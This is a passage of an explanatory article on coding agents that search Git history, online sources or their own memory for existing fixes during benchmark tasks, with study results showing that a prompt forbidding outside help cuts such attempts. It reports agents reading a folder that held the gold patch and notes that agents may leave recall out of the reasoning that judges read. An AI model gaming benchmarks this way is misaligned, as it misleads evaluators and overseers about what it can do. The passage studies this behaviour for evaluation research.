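All nine models had the same tools and instructions, so the differences between them come from the models themselves. However, the models differ in size, pretraining text and any training against cheating, as well as in their exposure to leaky repositories. DeepSeek's remark about how benchmarks are built suggests familiarity with such tasks, but the model could have learned about them from public discussions of the SWE-bench loophole, which have described the same setup since September 2025.

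Ordinary engineering habits probably explain some of the searches. Programmers who maintain an old version of the Linux kernel routinely copy fixes from newer versions, and Gui doesn't mention telling the agents not to do this. Habit is a poor explanation for searching Git's storage for unreachable commits or the disk for hidden tests, because programmers seldom have reason to do either.

Another possibility is that the searches come from general resourcefulness. A model that has learned to keep going until it solves a problem may try anything once it is stuck, which would explain why the searches were concentrated on hard tasks. But this pattern doesn't favor either explanation. Training reinforces a lookup most strongly when honest attempts at the same task fail, so a shortcut learned from leaks would also be concentrated on hard tasks.

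Opus 4.8 is a strong model and found many fixes in Cursor's tests, but it hardly searched for them here, so ability alone evidently doesn't make a model search. Anthropic may have trained it to avoid such searches, or it may have interpreted the instructions more narrowly than the other models did.

In its report on MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi describes keeping only the history up to the base commit, but MiMo-V2.6 Flash still searched on four of the ten tasks. This may not be evidence against Gui, because Zarov and colleagues found that some MiMo coding tasks still contained the answer, so some of the model's training environments may have leaked it.

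The *SWE-Master* results give some support to the idea that rewards matter. The model trained only by imitation had nearly twice as many runs flagged for Git hacking as the version that was also trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have weakened the habit because the most obvious lookups earned nothing. The imitation-only model's flagged runs also suggest that a model can search the Git history without ever having been rewarded for it, perhaps because it imitated other models that did.

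A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with the fixes in the repositories and one without, and then test both on Gui's 20 tasks. Until someone does this, training with the fixes present is a plausible cause of the searches, but how much it contributes is unknown.

### What a different prompt changes

In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) changed the agents' instructions instead of their training. They ran three open-weight models three times on each of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual, in containers without the repository's later history. The ordinary prompt neither allowed nor prohibited looking for an existing solution. A second prompt asked for an original solution, listed forbidden sources, including commits outside the current branch, and warned that the team would discard any solution if the agent had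 sought outside help.

These are the results without network access. A "successful" attempt is one that gave the agent useful information, whether or not its repair passed.

| Model | Prompt | Tasks solved | Runs with an attempt | Runs with a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ordinary | 71.2% | 58.7% | 25.2% |
| | original solution | 73.1% | 13.7% | 6.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | ordinary | 75.1% | 83.3% | 23.9% |
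| | original solution | 75.0% | 9.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | ordinary | 76.9% | 91.0% | 34.0% |
| | original solution | 79.0% | 13.2% | 8.7% |

With the network open, attempt rates under the second prompt ranged from 9.8% to 14.2%, so the range across both network settings is 9.4% to 14.2%.

Attempts here include both searches and recall from memory, in which an agent writes code based on what it says it remembers of the project's later versions. Ludwig and colleagues also count running `git log --all` as an attempt. Gui counts neither recall nor `git log --all`, so the two studies' results aren't comparable.

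Recall doesn't account for all of the high rates. Under the ordinary prompt without network access, DeepSeek searched the local Git history for later commits in 38.0% of its runs. GLM tried to reach the project's online sources in 57.7% of its runs, and Qwen in 66.1%. Even with recall excluded, each model's rate must be at least as high as its figure here.

No model succeeded by searching the local Git history, which is good evidence that the scrub worked. In almost all the successful attempts without network access, the model recalled the fix from memory, which no scrub can prevent. With the second prompt, agents searched the local history in only 1.2% to 4.7% of runs, and most of the remaining attempts relied on recall.

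Solve rates barely changed with the second prompt, and two of the three rose by about two points. The models may not have needed to remember the fix to solve the tasks. They may also have kept using what they remembered without mentioning it. The judges detect recall by reading the agent's reasoning, and a warning against recall may lead the agent to leave it out of that reasoning.

Ludwig and colleagues used the three models they were testing as judges, and the majority decided each case. Two of the researchers checked 400 of Qwen's runs and agreed with the judges on 87.8% of verdicts about attempts and 82.3% of verdicts about successes. Agreement was weaker where attempts were rare. In 100 runs with the second prompt and no network, the researchers found attempts in 14 and the judges in 11, but only four runs were in both groups.

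The sample favored tasks whose verdicts differed between settings, so its rates aren't typical. Still, for runs without network access, the researchers' own count fell from 82 in 100 under the ordinary prompt to 14 under the second. The prompt had a large effect, even if the judges often picked out the wrong runs.

Ludwig and colleagues repeated the test on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks. Without network access, models given the ordinary prompt made attempts in 56.6% to 86.7% of runs, although none of the attempts by GLM or Qwen helped. The second prompt reduced the range to 0.9% to 10.3%.

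These results suggest that many agents search because nobody has told them not to. They don't show where the tendency came from, since an instruction can suppress a habit whether or not it was learned. The results also come from finished models. During training, an agent that ignored the instruction and found a fix would still earn the full reward, so the instruction could lose its effect over time.

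### Other routes to the fix

Agents turned to GitHub in more than a third of the OpenSWE sessions that Zarov and colleagues audited after their scrub. The audit doesn't show how many would have done so without the scrub. The NVIDIA study gives a clearer comparison because it tested each model with and without network access. When Ludwig and colleagues cut off access under the ordinary prompt, the share of runs in which Qwen searched the local Git history rose from 19.8% to 38.7%, and the share with recall rose from 32.8% to 57.2%. Both shares also rose for the other two models.

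A builder can also leave the answer among the task's files. An early version of the harness used by Le and colleagues kept the gold patch in a folder the agent could read. On a bug in the programming language PHP, the agent's first six actions all involved that folder, and its repair was identical to the developers'.

### What agents lose without the earlier history

Starting a new repository with a single commit would have removed the old bluemonday fix, but it would also have removed the record of which commit last changed each line. The commit that last changed a buggy line may have introduced the bug.

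HAFixAgent, a repair agent that gives the model this kind of information, gained 4.4% on Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs, and 1.1% on BugsInPy, a similar collection for Python. These gains are modest, especially for an agent designed around history, and suggest that a benchmark can leave out repository history without making most tasks much harder. But some bugs depend on history more than others, including regressions such as the one in bluemonday.

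Removing the history may do more harm in training. Users' repositories normally have their full history, and a model that never sees a full history in training gets no practice at tracing a bug through old commits. It also doesn't practice telling useful history from irrelevant history, which matters in a project with thousands of commits.

The list of commit records in *SWE-Time* is a possible compromise because it keeps records of earlier changes and hides later ones. A builder who used such a list for repair tasks could omit a single record, such as the old bluemonday fix. The agent could still read in the other records why earlier developers had changed the code.
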